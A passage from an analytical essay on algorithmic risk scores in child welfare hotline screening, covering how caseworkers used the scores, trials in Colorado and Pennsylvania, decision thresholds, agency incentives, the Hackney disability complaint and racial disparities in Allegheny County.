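A team spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and about three on the first discussion. Teams in the trial's treatment group looked at the score only after that discussion, as the county had instructed, so they had usually made up their minds before they saw it.

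High scores changed two decisions. In one case, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker brought up the child's cuts again, which nobody could rule out as signs of abuse, and the team reversed its decision. In the other case, the team had planned to close a new report alleging sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, and they contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation.

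Both changes seem sensible. In both cases, the score prompted the team to look again at a doubt they already had, but it gave them no specific information about the child.

In the other discussions, the score made little difference. Teams found mid-scale scores useless. "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means," a caseworker said of a 12. The predicted removal rate appeared next to the score and would have answered the caseworker's question, but the teams discussed only the score. Some teams made a game of guessing the score before they looked at it.

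Caseworkers in Douglas County found reasons to dismiss scores that contradicted their judgment. One team closed a neglect referral that scored 19 because the boy had food and soap and had eventually got home from school. Other teams said that the model gave too much weight to old events or could not account for a parent having just stopped drinking. These objections were fair because the model used nothing from the current report. But caseworkers also blamed high scores on parents' criminal records, which the model did not use either. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

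The screening staff never questioned a score that agreed with their own judgment. But a team and a model can make the same mistake. If both overestimate a family's risk because of its long history with the agency, the matching score will make the team more confident, and nobody will look for the error.

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the scores and the decisions (*p* = 0.72), but the sample was small enough to miss one. The margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The result is still odd, because even teams that never saw a score should have investigated riskier families more often if they were judging the same risk that the model estimated. But the teams may have been judging something different, since they asked whether the report described a present danger, while the model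 estimated the chance of removal over two years.

The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. Scores changed two of the 207 decisions, but only some of the referrals had a score, so the rate among scored referrals was higher than two in 207. The transcripts are still the closest published view of staff using such a tool on real families, and they show that caseworkers consulted it as instructed but mostly worked as they had before.

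### Mornings with the score and afternoons without it

A much larger study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), reached a similar result using a different method. It examined a county in the western United States that introduced a removal score in December 2021. Because of a software limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Vaithianathan is the AFST's lead developer and so has an interest in how such tools perform.

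The data cover about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child on each referral. Teams could close a referral, send it for a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive assessment. They had an hour to review up to four referrals, or about 15 minutes each.

When the score was available, teams sent fewer low-risk referrals on for any response and directed more of the rest to the gentler assessment. In the most detailed analysis, the drop was about nine percentage points for children in the low and medium categories, which was borderline statistically significant. Teams did not investigate more high-risk referrals. The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, although teams consulted the score more often over time.

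A fading effect could mean that staff had stopped giving the score any weight, or that they had learned from it. Caseworkers signed up for sessions as their schedules allowed, so the same people could work some mornings and some afternoons. If they came to recognise low-risk families without the score, they would have closed more of those referrals in both sessions, and the difference between them would have shrunk. Haim and Vaithianathan raise this possibility but doubt that anyone learned so much from a tool they used a few times a month. They also suggest that the model may have become less accurate after the pandemic.

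The comparison is weaker than its size suggests. The method subtracts the difference between morning and afternoon decisions before the launch from the difference afterwards, but unreliable timestamps made it impossible to sort the earlier sessions into morning and afternoon. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, at the same average score. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the score increased investigations. The estimates of a decrease come from a smaller set of 6,845 records. One passage in the paper also describes higher screening rates for low-risk referrals, which is the reverse of its main conclusion.

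The researchers also tested whether the display itself influenced decisions. The screen sorted scores into five categories, coloured from green to red, and children just on either side of a boundary have almost the same predicted risk. Most boundaries made no difference to the decision, but where the colour changed from orange to red, teams investigated and chose the formal track more often. This fits the Douglas County transcripts, in which only scores near the top of the scale changed anyone's mind, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that decisions on high-risk referrals did not change overall.

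### Which errors a screener can catch

A score that staff rarely act on can do little damage through their decisions, but it cannot help children either. The Colorado trial, which found fewer hospital stays for child injuries, is a reason to care about that lost benefit. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies: a tool that staff may ignore tends to lose its effect, and the remedy is a rule that pushes them to follow it. They suggest that teams investigate high-scoring cases by default and give reasons when they do not, which is close to Allegheny County's high-risk protocol. Such a rule would make staff more likely to act on wrong scores as well as right ones.

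A high override rate does not show whether staff are correcting the model's errors. Suppose 100 referrals carry a high-risk notice, and 20 of them do not warrant an investigation. A supervisor who overrides half of those 20 and a quarter of the other 80 spares 10 families a needless investigation but closes 20 referrals that should have been investigated. The county would record 30 overrides, which might look like sound independent judgment even though 20 of them were mistakes. To detect those mistakes, the county would need the outcomes of the closed referrals, which are missing.

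Removing the score would not make screening consistent, because staff made inconsistent decisions before they had one. Erin Dalton, who directed the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". The case for a human check is that people have information the model lacks. How much they have depends on how long they get to read a file. To use it, they also need to feel free to disagree with the score, and they may not if they expect to be blamed when a child dies.

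The screener could catch some errors in the two brothers' score of 16 but might miss others. If a faulty query had added a referral that never happened, the screener could find the mistake by checking the record for a few minutes. If the teacher mentioned that a grandmother had moved in and now cooked for the boys every evening, the screener would know something that was not in any database. But if the score is high because courts have been quicker to remove children from families like theirs, the screener cannot learn that from the teacher or the boys' records. The screener may well think 16 is about right after years of watching the same agency and courts.

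## Agency incentives and the lack of a channel for correction

Suppose the supervisor closes the referral about the two brothers, and a month later the younger one dies of neglect. Reporters will find the closed referral, legislators will ask who approved it, and the screener and supervisor may lose their jobs. Suppose instead that an investigator visits and finds a full fridge and a sober mother. The mother may be frightened and ashamed, and she has good reason to tell nobody. The investigator closes the file, and the screener may never hear what happened.

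### Who bears the cost of each error

Haim and Vaithianathan argue that agencies can be expected to over-investigate, because a missed child is likely to bring bad publicity and political pressure, whereas the burden and stigma of a needless investigation fall on the family. Oregon DHS listed screeners' "natural risk aversion" among the possible causes of poor decisions when it explained why it had built a screening tool. But within two years, 13% of the reports Oregon investigated had led to a child's removal, and so had 8% of those it did not investigate. Caution can't have been the whole problem, because screeners who were merely too cautious would have left far fewer such children among the reports they closed.

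The people who call the hotline face a similar imbalance. The law requires mandated reporters, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse. In Pennsylvania, they commit a crime if they wilfully fail to report, but the law protects anyone who reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The duty doesn't cover the vaguer concerns that make up most GPS referrals, but a teacher who is unsure whether a concern counts as abuse is safer calling. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that this liability may lead teachers and health workers to report every hint of maltreatment.

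Residents and professionals in Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, made 19,372 reports of suspected child maltreatment in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025). Only 24.7% met the criteria for investigation, and investigators confirmed maltreatment in 15% of those, or fewer than 4% of all reports. This is some evidence of over-reporting, but nobody investigated the other three quarters, so nobody knows how many were true.

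### The same model with two thresholds

A rule from decision theory shows how the weight an agency gives to each error changes what it does with a prediction. Let *p* be the probability that a child is in danger, c_FP the cost of a false positive (here, a needless investigation) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (a closed referral about a child in danger). An investigation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the child is safe. Closing the referral has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. The agency should therefore investigate when

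*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

An agency that treats missing a case of harm as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation investigates when the predicted risk is above 1/20, or 5%. For an agency that treats it as only 3 times as bad, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. Suppose both agencies use the same calibrated model and receive the same 1,000 referrals, each about one child.

| Predicted chance of danger | Referrals | Children in danger | Agency with a 5% threshold | Agency with a 25% threshold |
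|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | Closes | Closes |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | Investigates | Closes |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | Investigates | Investigates |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | Investigates | Investigates |

The model behaves as specified in both agencies. The first agency investigates 500 families, 395 of them needlessly, and misses ten children in danger. The second investigates 200 families, 125 of them needlessly, and misses 40. The first agency therefore finds 30 more children in danger but needlessly investigates 270 more families, or nine for each additional child. Whether this trade-off is justified depends on how bad each kind of error is.

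The rule should weigh each error by its harm to children and families, but officials also feel the consequences for themselves. Suppose a county believes that missing a child is three times as bad as a needless investigation. Its managers feel the full weight of a missed child but only a sixth of the weight of a needless investigation, because few families complain in public. They therefore treat a missed child as 18 times as bad, which lowers their threshold for investigating from 25% to about 5%. This can happen without anyone choosing the lower figure, and no test of the model's accuracy would reveal it.

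The simple rule also assumes that an investigation prevents the harm. If investigations prevent it only half the time, the agency that weighs the errors 1 to 19 should investigate above 9.5%, not 5%. An agency also needs enough investigators to act on its threshold. If it can make only 200 visits, it will behave like the second agency in the table, however much it fears missing a child. Allegheny County may have been in a similar position. Putnam-Hornstein said in 2021 that the share of referrals the county investigated had stayed "totally flat" since the tool's launch, according to AP's *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*.

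The AFST predicts removal rather than danger, so nobody can infer from the county's cut-off exactly how it weighs the two errors. But the county had to weigh them when it chose to start the high-risk protocol at a score of 18.

### Removals after a publicised death

If blame lowers the threshold, removals should jump after a child's death makes the news. Critics of child protection agencies call this a foster-care panic. One of the best-known examples comes from England, where a trial in November 2008 revealed that Peter Connelly, a toddler the press called Baby P, had died although social workers and doctors had seen him many times. Local councils made about 6,500 care order applications in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the following year, according to Cafcass, the family courts' advisory service.

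The timing of the rise in applications fits a panic, but there are other possible explanations. Higher court fees and new procedures had held applications down during 2008, so part of the rise was probably a recovery. Applications also kept rising for several years after the headlines faded. Publicity can prompt more people to report their worries, which raises the number of removals even if social workers judge each family as before. And an agency that has been missing children in danger ought to remove more of them once it realises this. To show that the threshold for removal fell, a researcher would need to compare families in equal danger before and after the trial, but the records do not measure danger.

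### Kentucky's closed reports

In Kentucky, the public argument in 2026 has been about children whose cases the state did not investigate. Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk*, writes that the state screens out about half of the reports it receives, and that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year. Kentucky's screen-in rate is still slightly above the national rate. In 2024 the state screened in 44,353 of 91,234 referrals, or 48.6%, according to CWLA's *Kentucky's Children* (2026).

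In December 2025 a Kentucky legislative committee asked its staff to describe how the state screens reports of child maltreatment and to compile figures on the results. The Legislative Research Commission's resulting report, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, was adopted in October 2026 and discusses three common criticisms. The first two are that the screening criteria are narrower than the law's definition of maltreatment and that staff do not link repeated reports, both of which may cause the state to miss children. The third is that screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty, which suggests that the state also investigates some families because they are poor.

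Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) reports that the state investigated 58,778 reports in 2025 and did not investigate more than 61,000. Of those not investigated, 33,827 did not meet the criteria, and staff flagged another 27,695 as needing resources, so the state sometimes saw a problem even when it did not investigate. The article also reports that 79 of the deaths and near-deaths examined by a state review panel in 2024 followed a screened-out report, as did 63 in 2025.

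These numbers are a serious objection to the view that agencies err only towards investigating too much, but they do not show how many of the children an investigation would have saved. In one case, the state closed a report about the mental stability of a man in the household. Some months later, a five-month-old girl died while sharing a bed with him, his wife and a sibling. A caseworker had visited the home a month before her death and judged her sleeping arrangements appropriate.

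Kentucky closed about 47,000 reports in 2024, nearly 600 for each of the year's 79 deaths and near-deaths. Investigating them all would have roughly doubled the number of investigations. The best argument for a predictive risk model is that a reliable ranking of the closed reports would let the state look again at the most worrying few. Kentucky's hotline staff use a checklist called Structured Decision Making, not a risk score like the AFST's, so no such score contributed to their missing these children.

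Staff shortages help explain why fear of blame has not led Kentucky to investigate nearly everything. In 2016 the review panel warned that closing reports "may also serve to control workload". State law sets a limit of 25 cases per worker, but the average in June 2026 was 30. In one county where a child died in 2023, three investigators were doing the work of eight. A screener who fears blame may want to send on more referrals than the available staff can investigate.

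The panel gives Kentucky a formal way to learn from cases in which a child's danger was missed. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Kentucky Child Fatality And Near Fatality External Review Panel 2026 Update* (2026) describes an independent body with 17 voting members, created by law in 2013, that reviews deaths and near-deaths suspected to result from abuse or neglect. Agencies must answer the panel's recommendations, but it cannot make them carry those recommendations out. It has flagged screening problems for more than a decade, and a 2026 law widened its access to case records. Its remit covers only children who died or nearly died, so it has no duty to review investigations that should not have taken place.

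### What staff do not find out

An agency could correct its threshold more easily if screeners learned how their decisions turned out. That is hard in Allegheny County, where screening and investigation are separate jobs and screeners have little contact with investigators. A screener could look up a family later, but the office makes thousands of decisions a year, and a closed referral usually has no outcome to look up. The outcome most likely to reach everyone in the office is a death, so experience will tend to make screeners more cautious.

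The investigator can better recognise a needless visit. But the county hides the score from investigators to avoid influencing what they find, so they cannot report a misleading one. Ho and Burke spoke to Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for the county's agency, who could read the original report and the screening decision but never saw the tool. Biddle said officials brushed off questions about why the agency had investigated particular families.

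Some managers understand little about how their tools work. Brandon Nichols, director of the Los Angeles County agency, told the AP that the workings of its tool were "beyond our expertise and experience". A spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, said the county did not have the list of variables and weights because they were part of the developers' code. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein reply that they publish a description of the data and methods wherever a model is fully in use. An outside statistician can use that description, but a caseworker cannot learn from it that one family's score rests on a mistaken entry.

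### Why families do not know their scores

Parents would be the most likely to spot such an entry, but Allegheny County does not tell them the score. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, told Ho and Burke that a judge had once demanded a family's score and the county had resisted, arguing that the number might influence the proceedings. That concern is reasonable, since a judge who saw a 20 might be more willing to order a removal. But without the score, neither the judge nor the parents could check whether it was wrong.

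Erin Dalton, then director of the county's Department of Human Services, gave another reason, which was that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they need. This argument is weaker, because a parent who avoids a clinic for fear of a higher score is responding to the county's use of clinic records. Secrecy prevents this only while parents do not know the county uses those records. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the screeners, was torn about telling families because the tool is so complex.

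Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share risk scores with families if it adopted its tool, and one of its managers called it unethical not to. Douglas County, also in Colorado, said it would give the score to families who asked, though parents must first know that the score exists. In late 2023, an ACLU lawyer still knew of no agency that told parents or their lawyers the score, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*.

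An uncorrected mistake can affect a family for longer when a tool uses old records. The AP found that the Allegheny tool had sometimes counted parents' contact with the criminal justice system even if they were minors at the time or never faced charges. Charity Chandler-Cole, who sits on a Los Angeles County commission for children, was in foster care as a teenager after being arrested for shoplifting underwear for her sister. Years later, social workers came to her home because someone had falsely reported that a grand piano had been thrown at her nephew, though the family did not own a piano. Chandler-Cole wonders whether the local tool would take into account that the social workers had quickly cleared her, or that a court had expunged her offence. The developers say they left criminal history out of the Los Angeles tool, which should keep the offence from affecting her score, but not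 the false report.

Caseworkers in Douglas County also objected to the model's reliance on the past, though Eiermann and colleagues found no opposition to the tool on principle. An objection in a meeting may lead the team to disregard one score, but the same records will produce a similar score next time.

Some child safety advocates want agencies to keep more records. The advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures argues, in a handout on the North Carolina legislature's website, that agencies destroy information needed to protect children when they expunge old reports. Five closed reports about the same child may form a pattern that no single report reveals, and one criticism in Kentucky was that staff did not link repeated reports. But five calls from a hostile neighbour also look like a pattern, and it would be unfair to keep those reports without giving the parents a chance to explain them.

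### The Hackney family

The best-known complaint about the AFST comes from Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who live near Pittsburgh. The AP based its account on interviews, internal emails and legal documents, and the county declined to discuss the case. In autumn 2021, during a shortage of baby formula, the couple had to change brands, and their seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottles. Their paediatrician suggested ways to restore her appetite and later told them to take her to the emergency room. She was dehydrated and malnourished. As she recovered, the Hackneys asked when she could come home. Child welfare officials told them they had been negligent and placed her in foster care.

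Both parents have disabilities. Lauren Hackney has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew Hackney has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. When a social worker asked Andrew how often he fed the baby, he said twice a day. The social worker seemed appalled, but Andrew had left out the times the baby's mother, grandmother and aunt fed her. Frank, who represents Andrew, said that the girl was diagnosed in February 2023 with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste, and that she had continued to struggle with eating in foster care.

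The Hackneys suspect that the AFST marked them as dangerous because of their disabilities, but nobody has established this. They believe that hospital staff reported them, and a report about a dehydrated baby might have led to an investigation at any score. If the allegation met the legal definition of abuse, state law required an investigation regardless of the score. The county says that the staff who work with a family after screening never see the score. If so, the score could not have directly influenced the decision to remove the child.

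Frank's account conflicts with that last point. She told the ABA Journal that when the Hackneys asked how to get their daughter back, their caseworker answered that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". If the caseworker said this, the score may have reached someone who was not supposed to see it, or the caseworker may have been guessing or talking about something else. The county could settle the matter by giving the parents the score, which would dispel their suspicion if it was low and give them something to check if it was high.

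In October 2022 Frank filed a complaint with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division on the family's behalf, alleging disability discrimination. She filed or helped with similar complaints for two other families, one involving mental health and the other recovery from addiction. Two people told the Associated Press that the division's lawyers had urged them to submit complaints. In January 2023 the county said it had not heard from the department and knew of no concerns about the disability variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback. Parents who do not know which variables the tool uses are unlikely to raise concerns about them.

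According to Frank, the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. It is unclear whether the investigation has ended, and no findings are publicly known, so the discrimination claims remain allegations.

Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act bars public bodies from using screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein answers that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, computerised or not, considers parents' mental health and substance use. Her answer shows that the practice is common, but not that it is lawful. The county has also defended its past use of disability benefits data on the grounds that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. That is a reason to consider the child's disability, but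 not the parent's.

Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, says there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates, although child welfare agencies deal with a disproportionate number of them. According to a 2012 federal report, parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities had lost custody as much as 80% of the time. If some of those removals were unjustified, a model trained on removals would learn to treat disability as a sign of risk even where the children were in no extra danger.

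Almost two years after the case began, the girl was still in foster care. In July 2023 a judge allowed the parents two visits a week, with four supervised hours and three unsupervised. The court later postponed an October hearing until January 2024. A lawsuit reported by TribLive alleges that the county agency and a private adoption organisation told the foster parents they would help them adopt the girl.

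### Why agencies adopt and drop the tools

Public pressure has also influenced which agencies use risk scores. Los Angeles County turned to them after a series of widely reported child deaths. Oregon did so during a foster care crisis that led its governor to order an oversight board. Oregon's tool, introduced in 2018, used a child's race as a predictor and then applied a "fairness correction" to reduce bias. The state dropped it over equity concerns in June 2022, two months after Ho and Burke's investigation appeared.

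California spent $195,273 exploring a model that Putnam-Hornstein's team had developed, then abandoned the idea over concerns about racial equity. New Zealand scrapped an earlier project by Vaithianathan and colleagues after documents revealed that the responsible minister had objected, "These are children, not lab rats".

Illinois stopped using its tool in 2017 for a different reason. The tool had rated thousands of children as having at least a 90% chance of death or injury, while the head of the state's agency complained that it was failing to predict the worst cases. Those are failures of the model itself, and they came to light partly because children it had not flagged died. A model that led to too many investigations but flagged every child who later died would have been much less likely to attract such attention.

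The federal government has recently encouraged wider use of algorithms in child welfare. In 2022 the White House stressed that parents and social workers needed more openness about them, but the federal health department also funded a study, co-written by the AFST's developers, that presented Allegheny County's approach as a possible model for other places. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on foster care that promotes predictive analytics and AI for recruiting and keeping foster carers, matching them with children and directing federal money, though it does not single out hotline screening.

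A federal issue brief in March 2026 dealt with screening more directly. According to FREOPP, a think tank that supports the tools, the brief says predictive models may help agencies find the children at highest risk and avoid unnecessary investigations, provided that staff still make the decisions. Idaho now uses a model statewide, and Los Angeles County has extended its pilot to the whole county. FREOPP recommends independent reviews, public reporting and regular tests for bias. Its recommendations do not include telling families their own scores.

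## Measured effects on children, families and racial gaps

Supporters of risk scores can cite *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report for Safe and Stable Futures that links the Los Angeles County tool to a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths and a fall of about 20% in repeat hotline reports. Brodsky's employer, FREOPP, posted a web version that attributes the same figures to Allegheny County. Los Angeles is probably correct, because the Safe and Stable Futures version cites a slide presentation from that county's child welfare department.

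A fall in child deaths and near-deaths after a county adopts a tool does not show that the tool caused it. These events are rare, so the yearly count can change a lot by chance, and a county under pressure over child deaths often changes several things at once. The Los Angeles tool helps supervisors oversee investigations that have already begun, so its results would not show whether a score improves hotline screening.

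To measure how risk scores affect children, researchers need to know how similar children fare when staff have no score. They have tried to make this comparison in three randomised trials.

### Hospital visits in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran the trial with the best measure of harm to children, in one of Colorado's largest counties. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county's screening teams could see a removal score for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the rest. The study covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the teams almost never saw a score for the comparison group. Consulting the score was optional, but the teams wrote it in their notes for at least 73% of the referrals that had one.

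The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. They started counting 30 days after the referral because investigators sometimes send a child to a doctor for an older problem.

| Hospital visits | Per 100 children, no score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
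| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six drops has a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 21% drop in injuries amounts to 3.4 fewer visits per 100 children, and its margin of error runs from a drop of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

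Grimon and Mills rely mainly on an index that puts the six measures on a common scale and averages them. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (*p* = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on it than the others, so the effect is about a ninth of that difference. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. Other combinations gave similar results, though a simple count of separate visits fell by 13% with a *p*-value of 0.100. All six measures moved in the same direction, but they are not independent, because a single emergency visit for a broken arm counts as both an emergency and an injury.

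The largest effect was on the worst-off children. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell by 60%, from about 15 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000 (*p* = 0.004). Grimon and Mills had not planned this test either, and analyzing a result in many ways will produce some strong effects by chance. But most of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment were in that top 1%, so a real improvement in safety should show up there.

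In the agency's own records, the score had no detectable effect on new referrals or on removals. The trial was too small to reliably detect a change in removals. If the score had changed them by 15%, the researchers would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

The overall number of investigations did not change. Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they seem to have chosen better among the rest. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores. Grimon and Mills think the score prompted teams to weigh the new report against the family's history.

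This affects the case for a rule like Allegheny County's high-risk protocol. Among closed referrals with a score of 20, later harm to children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and about 0.1 above when they could. Automatically investigating every referral that scored 20 would therefore have found little that staff with the score had missed, though the estimate rests on few children (*p* = 0.07).

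A trial measures only the average effect. Suppose the score led teams to find 30 children in danger they would otherwise have missed, but also to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. The trial would show 20 fewer harmed children, and nobody could tell which 10 children were missed because of the score.

The evidence on race is much weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. When teams did not have the score, they investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. When teams had the score, the investigation rate for Black children was about 13 percentage points lower, but this estimate is imprecise. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than similar children to be investigated when teams did not have the score, and about equally likely when they did. Some groups in that comparison contained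 only a couple of dozen children, and siblings on the same referral count separately.

The 2026 version of the paper also corrects earlier drafts. One draft had reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, but the significance was the result of a software error. In the central estimates, the gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income still shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The researchers also dropped from the analysis 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

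### More placements in Northampton County

In 2021, Northampton County in eastern Pennsylvania hired the AFST developers' research centre to build a tool for a hotline that takes about 8,000 calls a year, according to the centre's own announcement (CSDA, 2021). Baron and colleagues then ran a 14-month randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records.

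The score increased foster care placements and services for children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The paper is under revision for an economics journal, according to Baron's website.

Public accounts differ on what the tool predicts. According to the county's description in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, a LehighValleyNews.com article, it predicts the chance of placement outside the home within the next year. That chance is about 1% for children in the lowest category and 38% for those in the highest. But in an interview for StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron spoke of removal "two years later". In both accounts the tool predicts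 the child's removal, the same outcome that increased when supervisors saw the score.

A rise in placements is a benefit only if those children needed to leave home, and the trial does not establish that. The fall in later referrals, which StateScoop presents as a sign of improved safety, could partly result from the placements themselves. For example, if each of 100 high-risk children has a 40% chance of a new report while living at home and no chance while in foster care, ten more placements due to the score would lower the expected number of children reported again from 40 to 36, even if no parent behaves differently. The extra services may also have helped families. Referrals alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but hospital records might.

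Before the trial, the county had used the tool in a riskier way, because a low score removed a human check. When a screener wanted to close a report, a supervisor ran it through the software and did not have to read the file if the score was between one and eight.

### The trial in Douglas County

In the third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman studied how the score affected decisions. According to Grimon and Mills, the three researchers found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but could not detect effects on what happened to children afterwards. Eiermann and colleagues, including all three researchers, describe the trial's impact as "unexpectedly modest".

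The pandemic disrupted the trial, whose design also made effects hard to detect. The trial randomized which teams saw scores on a given day, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. If half the teams see scores, a family with three referrals has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of having at least one handled by a team that sees them. Few of the families with the longest histories would therefore have stayed entirely in the comparison group. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by randomizing households instead of teams.

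None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens after staff have used a score for years. The effect on decisions faded in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Nobody has run a randomised trial of the AFST. Allegheny County introduced it for all General Protective Services (GPS) referrals at once, so Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the gap between Black and White children before August 2016 with the gap afterwards. They counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child. The comparison assumes that the gap would have continued its earlier trend without the AFST, and the researchers know of no other change to screening at that time.

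| Gap between Black and White referrals | Before the tool, in percentage points | Change | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 | −3.3 | *p* < 0.01 |
| Investigated, for similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 | *p* < 0.01 |
| Investigated, for similar referrals scoring 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 | *p* < 0.01 |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 | *p* < 0.01 |
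| Child removed within three months, adjusted for the trend in Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals | 3.5 | −1.7 | *p* < 0.10 |

The last row comes from the more careful design, which uses CPS referrals as a comparison because the tool plays no part in decisions about them. If courts or caseworkers had begun to treat Black and White families more equally for some other reason, the gap in CPS removals should have narrowed too, but it barely changed. This makes the tool a more likely cause. However, the estimate is less certain than the one from the simple comparison, and it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

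The 3.3-point reduction in the screening gap is an average over about three years. The gap partly widened again during that time, so the average overstates the reduction that remained by 2019. The quarterly estimates are also noisy, partly because the researchers' reference quarter happened to have an unusually small gap. The reduction in the removal gap was more lasting.

The racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed mostly because the agency intervened in fewer Black families, rather than in more White ones. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell by about four percentage points for Black referrals and by less than one for White referrals. In a similar comparison starting in 2015, the removal rate fell by about 1.4 points for Black referrals and rose by about half a point for White referrals.

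For high-scoring referrals, by contrast, the tool mainly increased investigations, and the change was six points greater for White children than for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues infer that the tool led to investigations of White families at high risk of removal whom screeners had previously passed over.

Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the launch, the racial gap also varied much less from one screener to another once they had the tool. Those with the largest gaps had moved closer to the average.

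### How much of the gap is unwarranted

Researchers try to estimate the unwarranted disparity, which is the difference in treatment between groups of children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They do this because equal investigation rates would be unfair if one group were in more danger.

In an invented example, 10% of referred Black children and 5% of referred White children would suffer maltreatment if left at home. Screeners investigate 80% of these children in both groups, along with 50% of the remaining Black children and 40% of the remaining White children. The overall investigation rates are 53% for Black children and 42% for White children, a gap of 11 points. There is no gap among children who would suffer maltreatment and a ten-point gap among the others. Weighting these gaps by the share of children in each category (7.5% and 92.5% if the groups are the same size)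 gives an unwarranted disparity of about nine points. The other two points reflect the higher risk to Black children in the example.

Rittenhouse and colleagues define a child as having the potential for maltreatment if the child, left at home, would enter foster care within six months. Nobody can observe this outcome for children the county investigated, so the researchers calculate a range for the unwarranted disparity in screening. It was between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards, a reduction of about 30%.

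The earlier range is close to the raw gap of 10.9 points, but differences in danger may still explain part of that gap. Few children enter foster care within six months, and the method treats all the others alike. If the two brothers in the hypothetical referral were hungry and unsupervised but no court would have removed them, they would count the same as children in a safe home. If courts remove Black children more readily than White children in equal danger, the method will also treat some unwarranted investigations of Black families as justified. The estimates can show a change over time, but they are a rough guide to how much unfairness is left.

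A hotline tool can also address only part of the racial gap in foster care placement. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study that found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19% of that disparity.

### Whether screeners make fewer mistakes

A narrower gap could harm children if the county achieved it by closing referrals about Black children in danger. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. A missed case is a closed referral followed by a removal within six months. A needless investigation is one followed by no removal in that time or, on another definition, one that confirmed no allegation.

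| Per 1,000 GPS referrals | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, and a child removed within six months | 30 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| Investigated, and no child removed within six months | 428 | 412 | 370 | 356 |
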